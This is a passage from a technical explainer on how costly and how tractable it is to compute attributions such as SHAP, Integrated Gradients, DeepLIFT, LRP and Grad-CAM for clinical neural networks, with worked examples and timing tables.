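Counting problems, such as how many ways there are to divide the list into two equal groups, belong to a class called #P. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for solving it would make every problem in #P fast to solve. #P-hard problems are generally considered much harder than problems in NP, since counting the solutions also shows whether there are any.

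Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, proved that when the features are independent, computing exact SHAP values is as hard as computing the model's average output, and no harder. It is at least as hard because the attributions add up to the patient's prediction minus the average prediction, so subtracting their sum from the patient's prediction gives the average.

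The other half goes from averages to attributions, and the two-factor risk model from the previous section shows how:

risk = 0.1 + 0.2*A* + 0.1*B* + 0.3*AB*

The average risk is 0.1 if neither factor is ever present and 0.7 if both always are. If each is present half the time, independently of the other, the average is 0.325. The four possible combinations are then equally likely, so their risks add up to 4 × 0.325 = 1.3. Subtracting 0.1 and 0.7 leaves 0.5 for the two combinations with a single factor, which matches the risks of 0.3 with *A* alone and 0.2 with *B* alone. With more features, averages at several different probabilities give enough equations to find the total for coalitions of each size. The Shapley formula needs only these totals, calculated once with the feature in question switched on and once with it off.

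How hard SHAP values are to compute therefore depends on how hard the model's average output is to find. This is easy for linear regression, because the average output is the output for average inputs. For a decision tree, one can multiply the number at each leaf by the chance of reaching it and add the results, and for a sum of trees one can add their averages. Networks built from sigmoid units, which turn a weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1, have no such shortcut, and Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that computing exact SHAP values for them is #P-hard.

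Logistic regression is in the hard group too, since it amounts to a single sigmoid unit, and dividing its predicted probability exactly among the inputs is hard. Doctors have read logistic regressions for decades without trouble by using the coefficients, which describe changes in the log-odds. On that scale the model is linear and its Shapley values are easy to calculate.

Exact SHAP values remain hard to compute even when a single reference patient replaces the average over patients. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) proved this in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, using a problem about weighted voting. Suppose three parties have 3, 3 and 1 votes, and a motion needs 6 to pass. The party with 1 vote never makes a difference, because the other two can pass the motion without it, and either of them together with it has only 4 votes. With many parties, determining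 whether a given party can ever make a difference is a hard problem of the same kind. Marzouk and colleagues showed how to build a sigmoid network that imitates any such vote. In that network, a party's attribution is above a certain small threshold exactly when its votes can change a result, so a fast method for computing exact SHAP values against one reference patient would also solve the voting problem quickly.

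The same paper gives polynomial-time methods for linear regression, decision trees and ensembles that sum their trees' numerical outputs, with either a single reference or a background set. The calculation is hard for ensembles in which each tree votes for a class and the output is only the winning class, as it is for neural networks. So a researcher who uses a tree ensemble can keep the calculation easy by explaining the total score instead of the final yes-or-no decision.

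*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) examines what makes a network hard to explain. It proves that computing exact SHAP values is NP-hard for binarized networks, whose weights and internal signals can only be +1 or −1, even with a single hidden layer. Such a network can represent a logical puzzle with many conditions of the form "*A* or *B* or not *C*". Each hidden unit checks one condition, and the output unit checks that all of them hold. Exact SHAP values would reveal whether the puzzle has a solution.

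The difficulty comes mainly from the width of the layers rather than their number. Marzouk and colleagues found that the calculation takes polynomial time if the number of units per layer stays below a fixed limit, however many layers there are. This is of little help with ordinary clinical networks, because the time grows exponentially with the width. If the time doubled with each added unit, a layer of 100 units would multiply it by about 10³⁰.

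These theorems are sound, but they only rule out a method that is both exact and fast for every possible network, including networks built to encode a puzzle. A network trained on patient records may be much easier. The theorems also concern exact values, and a doctor doesn't need an attribution that is correct to six decimal places. The sampling method described above gets within 0.01 for any network that outputs a probability, hard or not. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues describe KernelSHAP as more scalable but without formal guarantees, and leave the question of when good approximations are possible to future work. The proofs are a good reason not to wait for a version of TreeSHAP that works on all networks, but they don't show that KernelSHAP is impractical, since it doesn't perform the calculation they prove to be hard.

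### Timings from a dementia study

Fah and colleagues timed the methods on a small clinical dataset, the records of 255 older Canadians in the COMPASS-ND study. They trained models to tell healthy people from those with Alzheimer's disease, mild cognitive impairment, or subjective cognitive impairment, in which people report problems that tests don't confirm. The models used 64 to 75 features, such as grip strength, sense of smell and walking speed. The times below are averages for explaining one person's prediction.

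| Healthy people compared with | Features | KernelSHAP on neural network | LIME on neural network | KernelSHAP on logistic regression | TreeSHAP on tree models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 75 | 20.80 s | 0.04 s | 15.14 s | under 0.01 s |
| Mild cognitive impairment | 65 | 33.21 s | 0.08 s | 24.55 s | under 0.01 s |
| Subjective cognitive impairment | 64 | 5.67 s | 0.05 s | 4.54 s | under 0.01 s |

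KernelSHAP took more than a hundred times as long as LIME on the same network, and TreeSHAP was faster than both. KernelSHAP took longer on the task with 65 features than on the one with 75, so its running time did not depend only on the number of features.

In the logistic regression column, KernelSHAP took roughly three quarters as long as it did on the neural network, even though a forward pass through a logistic regression is a single weighted sum and takes almost no time. It probably spent most of that time on overhead such as preparing the altered records. On models this small, better software might reduce the running time more than a faster network would.

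LIME was fast, but its attributions for the neural networks were less stable than SHAP's. Fah and colleagues also made very small changes to each person's data and measured how much the attributions moved. LIME's moved more than SHAP's in all three tasks, and about seven times as much in the Alzheimer's task.

Even the slowest of these times would be acceptable for one patient. Explaining the predictions for all 176 people in the task on mild cognitive impairment would take a little over an hour and a half. The neural network was also a weak choice for these data. In the task on subjective impairment, it reached an AUC of only 0.57, barely above chance, while random forests and gradient-boosted trees both reached 0.89. The most accurate models here were also the ones that TreeSHAP explains almost instantly.

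### When the cost matters

Large inputs, slow networks and large numbers of patients multiply each other's effect on KernelSHAP's running time, so the method can be practical in one project and impractical in another that looks fairly similar.

The number of inputs matters mostly when the researcher wants a separate attribution for each one. For the 50,176 pixels of a small chest X-ray, SHAP samples 102,400 coalitions by default. If the researcher first divides the image into 100 patches, as LIME does, the default falls to 2,248. Almost nobody needs an attribution for a single pixel, but a doctor may want to see one for a single diagnosis or test result in a patient's history, and grouping the codes could hide it.

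The time for one pass can vary even more than the number of passes. Gauthier and colleagues could run their small network 25,000 times in a few seconds. If a large model took a tenth of a second per pass, the same explanation would take about 40 minutes. The passes don't depend on each other, so a hospital with ten processors could finish in a tenth of the time, but it would use the same amount of computation.

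The structure of trees and linear models removes the computational problem altogether. General neural networks have no comparable shortcut to exact Shapley values, so the complaint about computation is mostly about them.

The number of patients matters mainly to developers. Explaining all 523,208 test predictions in the hourly intensive-care task, at 934,400 passes each, would take about 4.9 × 10¹¹ passes. At 10,000 passes a second, that would take about a year and a half, so a developer would have to explain only a sample.

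A small network that predicts one patient's risk from 30 laboratory values has none of these problems. With 50 background records, KernelSHAP's default setting requires 105,400 passes, which take about ten seconds at the same speed. Computing time therefore can't be the reason a researcher prefers a saliency method for such a network.

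## The case for saliency methods

With 3,648 inputs and 100 background records, KernelSHAP needs 934,400 forward passes to explain one patient's prediction. The simplest saliency method produces all 3,648 attributions from one forward pass and one backward pass, but those attributions can be badly wrong. Researchers developed most of the other saliency methods to fix a particular fault in an earlier one, and some of these methods need more passes.

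### Why gradients are cheap

One way to measure how sensitive a network is to its inputs is to change one input at a time slightly and rerun the network after each change. For 3,648 inputs this takes 3,649 runs, including one on the unchanged data. The results are also inexact. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026) explains that a larger change gives a worse approximation to the derivative, while a smaller one increases the rounding error.

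The backward pass gives exact derivatives and does much less work, because the inputs share most of the calculation. Consider the toy network from the first section:

score = 2 × max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) − max(0, *a* − *b*)

For the patient with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, both units are active. The backward pass first finds the score's derivative with respect to each unit, which is 2 for the first and −1 for the second. It then uses these two numbers for both inputs. Raising *a* raises both units, so the score's derivative with respect to *a* is 2 − 1 = 1. Raising *b* raises the first unit and lowers the second, so the derivative with respect to *b* is 2 + 1 = 3. A third input would add a few multiplications in the first layer but wouldn't require another run of the network.

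As a general limit, computing one output together with all its derivatives takes less than six times as many operations as computing the output alone, according to the survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015). The survey's typical figure is two to three times, while *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) puts it somewhat higher, often at four to five. In the survey's timings for a chemistry formula with 50 variables, finding all 50 derivatives with a backward pass took 1.96 times as long as calculating the formula, whereas changing the variables one by one took 28.6 times as long. A reasonable working figure is that one gradient, including its forward pass, takes about as much computation as three forward passes.

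The backward pass needs more memory because the computer has to keep the forward pass's intermediate results until the backward pass has used them.

### Plain gradients

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used gradients to show which pixels matter to an image network. As LIME later did, they approximated the network near one image with a linear model, but they got that model's weights directly from the gradient, without running the network on thousands of altered copies of the image. They displayed the absolute value of each pixel's derivative as a heatmap.

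They tested the heatmaps in a 2013 contest for locating objects in photographs. Their network had learned only from labels such as "dog", with no information about where the dog was. With five guesses per image, it failed on 46.4 per cent of images, compared with 29.9 per cent for the winner, whose training had included the locations. So the network's gradients contained information about where the object was.

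Researchers often multiply each derivative by the input's value, a variant called gradient × input. This restores the sign and resembles multiplying each coefficient in a logistic regression by the patient's measurement. It also introduces an implicit baseline of zero.

Both versions fail when the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give this example:

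*f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*)

Suppose a function has a single input, *x*, and its output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is 0, so *x* gets no credit, although the output would be 0 if *x* were 0. Similarly, if a network's predicted risk rises with blood lactate only up to some level, the plain gradient would give lactate an attribution of zero for the patients with the highest lactate levels.

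Many clinical networks end by converting a score to a probability, which causes a similar problem. The slope of this conversion is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability. The slope is 0.25 at a risk of 50 per cent and about 0.01 at 99 per cent, so all the gradients are about 25 times smaller for the patient at higher risk. Researchers can avoid this by explaining the score instead of the probability, as Simonyan and colleagues did, but units inside the network can still level off.

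Gradient × input can also greatly overstate an input's contribution. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a unit that computes max(0, *x* − 10). At *x* = 10.01 the unit outputs 0.01, but gradient × input gives *x* a contribution of 10.01. When *x* is just below 10, the contribution is zero.

### Integrated Gradients

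Sundararajan and colleagues' solution was to look at the gradient all the way from a baseline to the patient. Their method, Integrated Gradients, moves every feature from its baseline value to the patient's value at the same time and in proportion, and averages the gradient along the way. The attribution for feature *i* is:

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ at the point *x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)] *d*α

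*F* is the network's output, *x* is the patient's data and *x*′ is the baseline. α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the patient's data. In the example above, with a baseline of 0 and *x* = 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change in *x* (2) gives an attribution of 1.

The attributions always add up to the difference between the model's output for the patient and its output for the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and it is the same as efficiency for Shapley values.

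Software approximates the integral with an average over a limited number of points. With five evenly spaced points in the example (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2), the gradient is 1 at two of them and 0 at the other three, so the attribution is 0.8. With 25 points it is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5 per cent of the correct figure, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They advise users to check the total and add steps if it is off. This check is useful and takes almost no extra computation, but errors in individual attributions can cancel out and leave the total correct.

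The choice of baseline matters as much as it does for SHAP. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that carries no signal and produces an output near zero, such as a black image. The formula multiplies by *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ, so a feature that equals its baseline value always gets an attribution of zero. The air around a collapsed lung looks dark on a chest X-ray. If a network detected the condition from that darkness, an explanation with a black baseline could leave most of the area blank. If the baseline is the average patient, an average heart rate gets an attribution of zero even if the network relies on it. Shapley values measured against a single reference patient have the same limitation.

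Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. In the one image they show, the attributions fall on a few small areas that appear to be lesions, and are positive around the edges and negative inside. They conclude that the network concentrates on the boundaries of lesions, which is plausible, but one image isn't enough to establish it.

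### When Integrated Gradients matches Shapley values

In the two-factor risk model used earlier, risk = 0.1 + 0.2*A* + 0.1*B* + 0.3*AB*, and the patient has both factors. For this patient, the derivative with respect to *A* is 0.2 + 0.3*B* = 0.5, and the derivative with respect to *B* is 0.1 + 0.3*A* = 0.4. These add up to 0.9, although the two factors together raise the risk by only 0.6, because the plain gradient counts the interaction twice. Along the straight path from the baseline, the interaction's part of each derivative grows steadily from 0 to 0.3 and averages 0.15.

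| Method | *A* | *B* | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| Shapley values | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.6 |

The last two rows match whenever the model is a sum of products in which no feature appears more than once in the same product, since both methods then split each interaction equally. They can differ for other models, such as *f* = *x*²*y* when both features are 0 at the baseline and 1 for the patient. Changing only one feature leaves the output at 0, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/2. On the straight path, *x* and *y* both equal α. The derivative with respect to *x* is 2*xy* = 2α², which averages 2/3, and the derivative with respect to *y* is *x*² = α², which averages 1/3.

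If *x* and *y* are measurements such as blood pressure, giving more credit to *x* is defensible, because the output responds more strongly to it. This is harder to defend if they are yes-or-no factors, coded as 1 or 0. The functions *x*²*y* and *xy* then give the same prediction for every possible patient, but Integrated Gradients gives *x* 2/3 of the credit and *y* 1/3 for *x*²*y*, and splits the credit equally for *xy*. The difference comes entirely from values between 0 and 1, which no patient can have.

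Sundararajan and colleagues also justify Integrated Gradients with axioms. They prove that, among methods that add up gradients along a single path, only the one that uses a straight path always gives equal credit to features with identical roles. But they acknowledge that Shapley values, which average over many paths, satisfy the same axioms, and they call a preference between the two results "somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey similarly note that each proof that singles out Integrated Gradients fixes the type of method and the path in advance. The axioms are therefore a good reason to choose Integrated Gradients over the plain gradient, but a weak reason to choose it over SHAP.

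### DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation

Integrated Gradients needs tens or hundreds of gradients. DeepLIFT, proposed by Shrikumar and colleagues, also handles outputs that have levelled off, but it needs only one backward pass. It runs the network on the patient's data and on a reference input, and records how much each unit's input and output change between the two. The backward pass then uses the ratio of the output change to the input change in place of each unit's derivative.

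In the toy network, with a reference of zero for both inputs, the sum inside the first unit rises by 1.5, from −1 to 0.5, while the unit's output rises by 0.5. The ratio of the output's rise to the sum's rise is 1/3. In the second unit, the sum and the output both rise by 0.5, so the ratio is 1. The contribution of *a* is then 2 × 1/3 − 1 = −1/3, and that of *b* is (2 × 1/3 + 1) × 0.5 = 5/6.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) takes a slightly different approach. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the network's output, treat it as a quantity of "relevance", and divide it among the units of the layer below, then among those of the next layer down, until it reaches the inputs. The total stays the same in every layer. The share that unit *k* passes down to unit *i* is:

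*R*ᵢ←ₖ = *R*ₖ × *z*ᵢₖ / Σₕ *z*ₕₖ

*R*ₖ is the relevance of unit *k*, and *z*ᵢₖ is unit *i*'s contribution to unit *k* in the forward pass, which is the value of unit *i* multiplied by the weight of the connection. The formula gives the same attributions as DeepLIFT on the toy network.

| Method | *a* | *b* | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.33 | 0.83 | 0.5 |
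| DeepLIFT | −0.33 | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| LRP | −0.33 | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| Shapley values | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

DeepLIFT agrees with Integrated Gradients here because the toy network has only one hidden layer. LRP agrees only because the calculation above ignored the constant −1 in the first unit. If the constant takes a share of the relevance like any other input, LRP gives 1 and 1.5, the same as gradient × input. Shrikumar and colleagues report that, without adjustments for numerical stability, the original LRP rules were equivalent to gradient × input apart from a scaling factor. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that several rules can satisfy, so a researcher who reports using LRP also needs to say which rule.

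One reason to adjust the shares is that contributions can nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 1 and −0.99, the total is 0.01, and their shares become 100 and −99 times the relevance being divided between them. A common remedy is to add a small number to the magnitude of the total before dividing by it. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used this rule in the final layer, and another rule in the convolutional layers, of networks that classify tissue images.

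DeepLIFT and LRP both give up an axiom that Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance: two networks that produce the same output for every input should get the same attributions. For inputs that are never negative, these two formulas always agree:

*f* = max(0, *x* − 1 − *y*)

*g* = max(0, max(0, *x* − 1) − *y*)

At *x* = 3 and *y* = 1, both outputs are 1. With a reference of zero, DeepLIFT attributes 1.5 to *x* and −0.5 to *y* for *f*, but 2 and −1 for *g*. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. Networks trained separately will hardly ever compute exactly the same function, so this exact case is unlikely to arise in practice. But it shows that a DeepLIFT attribution depends partly on the network's internal structure, even where differences in structure don't change any patient's prediction.

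Shrikumar and colleagues also criticize Integrated Gradients. When a unit outputs the smaller of two inputs, the method gives all the credit to the smaller input, even though raising either input alone from zero would not raise the output. The basic version of DeepLIFT has the same fault. A second version treats positive and negative influences on a unit separately, averages over the order in which they are added, and gives each input half the credit.

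They tested this on simulated DNA sequences containing two planted patterns. When the network had to detect both patterns together, Integrated Gradients sometimes gave one of them no positive credit, and the second version of DeepLIFT corrected this. They also tried to turn one handwritten digit into another by erasing the pixels that each method ranked highest. Integrated Gradients did about as well as gradient × input, which suggests that levelling off was rare in that network. Integrated Gradients fixes a real fault, but that fault may not affect every network enough to justify the extra passes.

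### Grad-CAM

An X-ray network may give separate scores for pneumonia, an enlarged heart and a collapsed lung, and a doctor would want a separate heatmap for each. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) found that earlier gradient heatmaps were poor at distinguishing between classes. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the heatmap for "cat" was almost identical to the one for "dog".

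Their method works on convolutional networks, which scan an image with many small filters. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that shows how strongly the filter responded in each part of the image. Grad-CAM uses the maps from the last convolutional layer, where the filters tend to respond to whole parts of objects. It calculates one weight for each map and then adds up the weighted maps:

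αₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*y*/∂*A*ᵏᵢⱼ

heatmap = max(0, Σₖ αₖ *A*ᵏ)

Here *y* is the score for the disease, *A*ᵏ is feature map *k*, and *Z* is the number of cells in the map. The weight αₖ is the average gradient of the score over the map. Suppose one map has a weight of 0.5 and a value of 4 in a cell over the left lung, and another has a weight of −0.2 and a value of 3 in the same cell. The heatmap's value there is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. Negative totals are set to zero, so the heatmap can't show findings that counted against the disease. Its values also don't add up to the score.

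Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and only part of a backward pass, because it stops at the last convolutional layer. Its heatmaps looked very similar to those made by covering the image patch by patch, which takes far longer. Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM's heatmaps to draw boxes around objects. These boxes missed the object in 56.5 per cent of images, compared with 61.1 per cent for boxes based on plain gradients from the same image network.

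The heatmaps are coarse because the last feature maps are small, 14 by 14 cells in two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. If the X-ray is 35 centimetres wide, a cell is 2.5 centimetres wide, which is fine enough to point to part of a lung but too coarse to outline a small nodule. Enlarging the grid to fit the image makes the colours look smooth but adds no detail.

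### Gradient-weighted attention

Many newer networks for patient histories are transformers, which treat a history as a sequence of tokens, for example one per diagnosis or test result. In each attention layer, the network updates every token with a weighted average of information from all the others. The weights form an attention map, a table with one row and one column per token. Each layer has several maps, one for each "head".

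It is tempting to read the attention weights as attributions, since the network computes them anyway. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, object that this ignores the rest of the network. The weights are also the same whichever outcome one wants to explain. Their method combines the attention maps with gradients and with relevance scores similar to those of LRP. A few months later, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, replaced the relevance scores with the attention weights themselves:

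*Ā* = average over heads of max(0, ∇*A* × *A*)

*R* ← *R* + *ĀR*

*A* is an attention map, and ∇*A* contains the derivative of the chosen output with respect to each weight in *A*. The first line multiplies them entry by entry. A token with an attention weight of 0.6 but a derivative of 0 gets 0, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a derivative of 2 gets 0.2. *R* is a table of how much each token influences each other token. At the start each token influences only itself, and the second line updates the table at every layer. The attributions are in the row of *R* for the token the network uses to make its prediction.

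This method takes one forward and one backward pass. Like Grad-CAM, it discards negative values, so it can't show that a normal test result lowered a patient's risk. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) notes that for images, methods based on attention maps can only score whole patches, because patches are the tokens.

### How many passes each method needs

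The table below compares the methods, counting a gradient as three forward passes. The figures for LIME and KernelSHAP are for their default settings on the intensive-care network, which has 3,648 inputs.

| Method | Passes per explanation | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 forward, part of 1 backward | under 3 |
| Plain gradient, gradient × input | 1 forward, 1 backward | 3 |
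| Gradient-weighted attention | 1 forward, 1 backward | about 3 |
| LRP | 1 forward, 1 backward | 3 to 10 |
| DeepLIFT | 2 forward, 1 backward | about 4 |
| Integrated Gradients, 20 steps | 20 forward, 20 backward | 60 |
| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | 50 forward, 50 backward | 150 |
| Integrated Gradients, 300 steps | 300 forward, 300 backward | 900 |
| LIME | 5,000 forward | 5,000 |
| KernelSHAP, 1 background record | 9,344 forward | 9,344 |
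| KernelSHAP, 100 background records | 934,400 forward | 934,400 |

*Efficient Explanations from Empirical Explainers* (2021) counts Integrated Gradients the same way, so 20 steps take 40 passes. The range for LRP is based on *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022), which found that the special rules add some computation, but the total stays within about ten times the original.

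If a forward pass takes a millisecond, Integrated Gradients with 50 steps takes 0.15 seconds and KernelSHAP with 100 background records takes 16 minutes, about 6,000 times as long. Much of that gap arises because Integrated Gradients uses only one baseline here. With a single reference patient, KernelSHAP would take about 60 times as long. Averaging Integrated Gradients over 100 baselines would take about 15 seconds. *IG2* (2024) describes a variant that uses about ten references and roughly 20 times as many gradients as the original. The variant was still much faster than KernelSHAP on data with many inputs, even when KernelSHAP worked with image patches instead of pixels.

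Fan and colleagues timed several of these methods on hospital records. Integrated Gradients with 50 steps was 36 per cent faster than LIME, even though they ran LIME with only 200 altered copies instead of the usual 5,000. By the count above, Integrated Gradients should take about three quarters as long as LIME at these settings, which is close to what they found. Gradient-weighted attention was about 15 times faster than Integrated Gradients. Based on the number of passes, it should have been 50 times faster, so other work, such as preparing the data, probably took some of the time.

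### Does the length of the record matter?

*Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (2026) chose Integrated Gradients over SHAP because the computation Integrated Gradients requires "is independent of sequence length". Only the number of passes is independent of length. With 50 steps, the method takes 50 forward and 50 backward passes whether a patient has ten codes or ten thousand, but each pass takes longer when the record is longer.

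Even in a simple network, a forward or backward pass has to process every input, so *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) treats the computation in a pass as proportional to the number of features. In a standard transformer, the computation can grow faster because each attention map has an entry for every pair of tokens. A record of 474 codes, the average in the New York data described earlier, makes about 225,000 pairs. A record of 2,048 events makes 4.2 million, and one of 20,232 codes, the median in the sepsis study, makes 409 million, more than 1,800 times as many as the first. Memory may run out before computing time becomes the limit, because if the software stores the largest of these maps in full, at 4 bytes per number, each head in each layer takes up 1.6 gigabytes.

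Doubling a record from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens increases the computation per pass up to fourfold for both Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP. It also raises KernelSHAP's default number of coalitions from 4,096 to 6,144, so KernelSHAP has to run more passes. Integrated Gradients therefore scales better with record length, although its computation also grows.

### What saliency methods require

Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT need a baseline, and researchers choose very different ones. In *MIMIC-IF*, Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2021) explained predictions of death in intensive care using baseline values drawn at random between 0 and 1, while others use zeros. Plain gradients need no baseline, but Shrikumar and colleagues regard this as a weakness, because gradients describe only how the model behaves at the patient's exact values.

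The model must also have useful derivatives, which rules out decision trees. Some neural networks lack derivatives for certain inputs. One of the five networks that Meng and colleagues studied looks up each category, such as a type of insurance, in a table of learned vectors. The output has no derivative with respect to the category itself, so they did not apply gradient methods to that network. For words and diagnosis codes, researchers often solve this problem by computing attributions for the numbers in the vector and adding them up. LRP works with units that have no derivative, but LRP and DeepLIFT both need a rule for every type of layer. In 2017, Shrikumar and colleagues listed how to apply DeepLIFT to recurrent networks, a common type for hourly patient data, as an open question. Integrated Gradients needs only ordinary gradients, which standard software computes for almost any network.

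Finally, the researcher needs the network's weights, which a hospital that uses a supplier's model may not have. The hospital could estimate each gradient by changing the inputs one at a time. But with 3,648 inputs, 50 steps of Integrated Gradients would take 182,450 forward passes, about 20 times as many as KernelSHAP needs with one reference patient.

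## The case for keeping Shapley values and computing them faster

Some researchers accept that KernelSHAP is slow on deep networks but see this as an engineering problem rather than a reason to give up Shapley values. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) write in *FastSHAP* that the computation required has kept people from using Shapley values widely on large models, and that a faster algorithm can change this. They train a second network to produce the values. Other researchers group the inputs into blocks, use gradients instead of coalitions, or choose the coalitions more carefully.

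### Merging inputs into blocks

Grouping several inputs into one feature, as in the earlier example with all 48 hours of each variable, reduces the number of coalitions. Each group then counts as one player and gets a single Shapley value.

Suppose a researcher divides the 48 hours of the intensive-care task into eight six-hour periods and treats each of the 17 variables in each period as one block. This reduces the 3,648 inputs to 136 players. SHAP's default number of coalitions falls from 9,344 to 2,320, so an explanation with 100 background records takes 232,000 forward passes instead of 934,400. The estimates also become more accurate, because the regression has 17 coalitions for each attribution instead of fewer than three.

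The blocks can also depend on the patient's record. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) explains a recurrent network that detects when a criminal has taken over a bank account. A customer's history may be long, but often only the last few events matter, so TimeSHAP merges the older ones into a single block. To decide where to cut, it first separates the latest event from all the earlier ones and calculates exact Shapley values for these two players, which takes only four coalitions. It then moves the cut back one event at a time, recalculating the values each time, until the older part's value falls below a chosen threshold. In a history of 60 events, merging the oldest 53 leaves eight players and reduces the number of possible coalitions from 2⁶⁰ to 256. Bento and colleagues found they could shorten the histories their model flagged as fraud to 10 per cent of the original length.

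Patients' histories may not shorten so well. If a diagnosis of diabetes ten years ago still raises a patient's risk, TimeSHAP has to keep every event since then separate. The threshold also applies to the older part's total, so if an old diagnosis raises the risk and an old operation lowers it by the same amount, TimeSHAP could group both into the block and hide their separate effects. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition*, Escudero-Arnanz, Soguero-Ruiz and colleagues (2024) nevertheless adapted the method to a recurrent network that follows intensive care patients in a Madrid hospital and predicts infections resistant to several drugs. The factors they identified included earlier cultures without resistant bacteria and the use of particular antibiotics.

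WindowSHAP, which Nayebi and colleagues designed for clinical time series in 2023, merges consecutive time steps into windows. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (2025) describes a dynamic version that uses wide windows for uninformative stretches and narrow ones around critical events.

Merging inputs saves time only if the software does it before calculating the Shapley values. *ShaTS* (2025) tested this on data from an industrial plant with 44 sensors and actuators. When each device's inputs were merged into one block, the time per explanation stayed nearly constant as the record grew longer. Calculating separate values for each time step and adding them up afterwards soon took more than a second per explanation.

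The two procedures can also give different answers. Suppose a patient's risk rises by 0.3 only if heart rate is high in two particular hours and the patient is taking a certain drug. If the two hours and the drug are three separate features, each gets 0.1, so heart rate gets 0.2 in total. If the two hours are merged into one block, only two features remain, and heart rate and the drug get 0.15 each. Merging therefore changes how much credit heart rate receives. It also hides which hour mattered, because every time point in a block gets the same attribution (*An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, 2025).

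*GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) merges across variables as well as time. It first groups variables that tend to change together, then cuts each group's record wherever its statistical behaviour shifts. Its tests included ten-second electrocardiograms (ECGs) with 12 leads and 1,000 time points, where it reduced 12,000 values per patient to about 32 blocks. Some groups make anatomical sense, such as V2 and V3, leads that sit side by side on the chest.

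The table shows their timings for the ECGs and data from a power transformer, using a recurrent network and the largest sampling budget they tried. SequenceSHAP and TSHAP also merge time steps. The deletion score measures how much the network's error grows when averages replace the values with the highest attributions, so a higher score is better.

| Method | Seconds per sample, power data | Seconds per sample, ECG | Deletion score, ECG |
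|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.026 | 0.083 | 0.066 |
| TimeSHAP | 2.001 | 29.721 | 0.098 |
| SequenceSHAP | 0.764 | 3.002 | 0.132 |
| WindowSHAP | 0.534 | 0.247 | 0.087 |
| TSHAP | 0.465 | 0.281 | 0.087 |
| GroupSegment-SHAP | 0.473 | 2.381 | 0.171 |

KernelSHAP is the method researchers are trying to speed up, yet it is the fastest here because Kim and Park gave it a budget of only 50 samples. SHAP's default for 12,000 inputs would be 26,048. Fifty samples can't determine 12,000 attributions, and KernelSHAP had the lowest deletion score on all four of their datasets. The budgets may also be unequal. For GroupSegment-SHAP, the 50 refers to random orders of the blocks, and each order needs a run of the network for every block, or about 1,600 runs per ECG.

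GroupSegment-SHAP scored about twice as high as WindowSHAP on the ECGs but took nearly ten times as long. Its blocks also had to last at least a second, which is longer than one heartbeat at 75 beats a minute. The explanation therefore can't single out one part of a heartbeat, such as the ST segment, which doctors check for signs of a heart attack.

### DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP

SHAP's software includes two methods for neural networks that don't sample coalitions at all. DeepSHAP runs DeepLIFT once for each record in the background set and averages the results. GradientSHAP, or expected gradients, does the same kind of averaging with Integrated Gradients. It doesn't follow the whole path from each background record to the patient. It picks a record at random, picks a random point on the straight line between that record and the patient, and calculates the gradient there:

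attributionᵢ = average of (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × [∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ at the point *x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)]

Here *x* is the patient's record, *x*′ is the background record and α is a random number between 0 and 1. The average is over many random draws.

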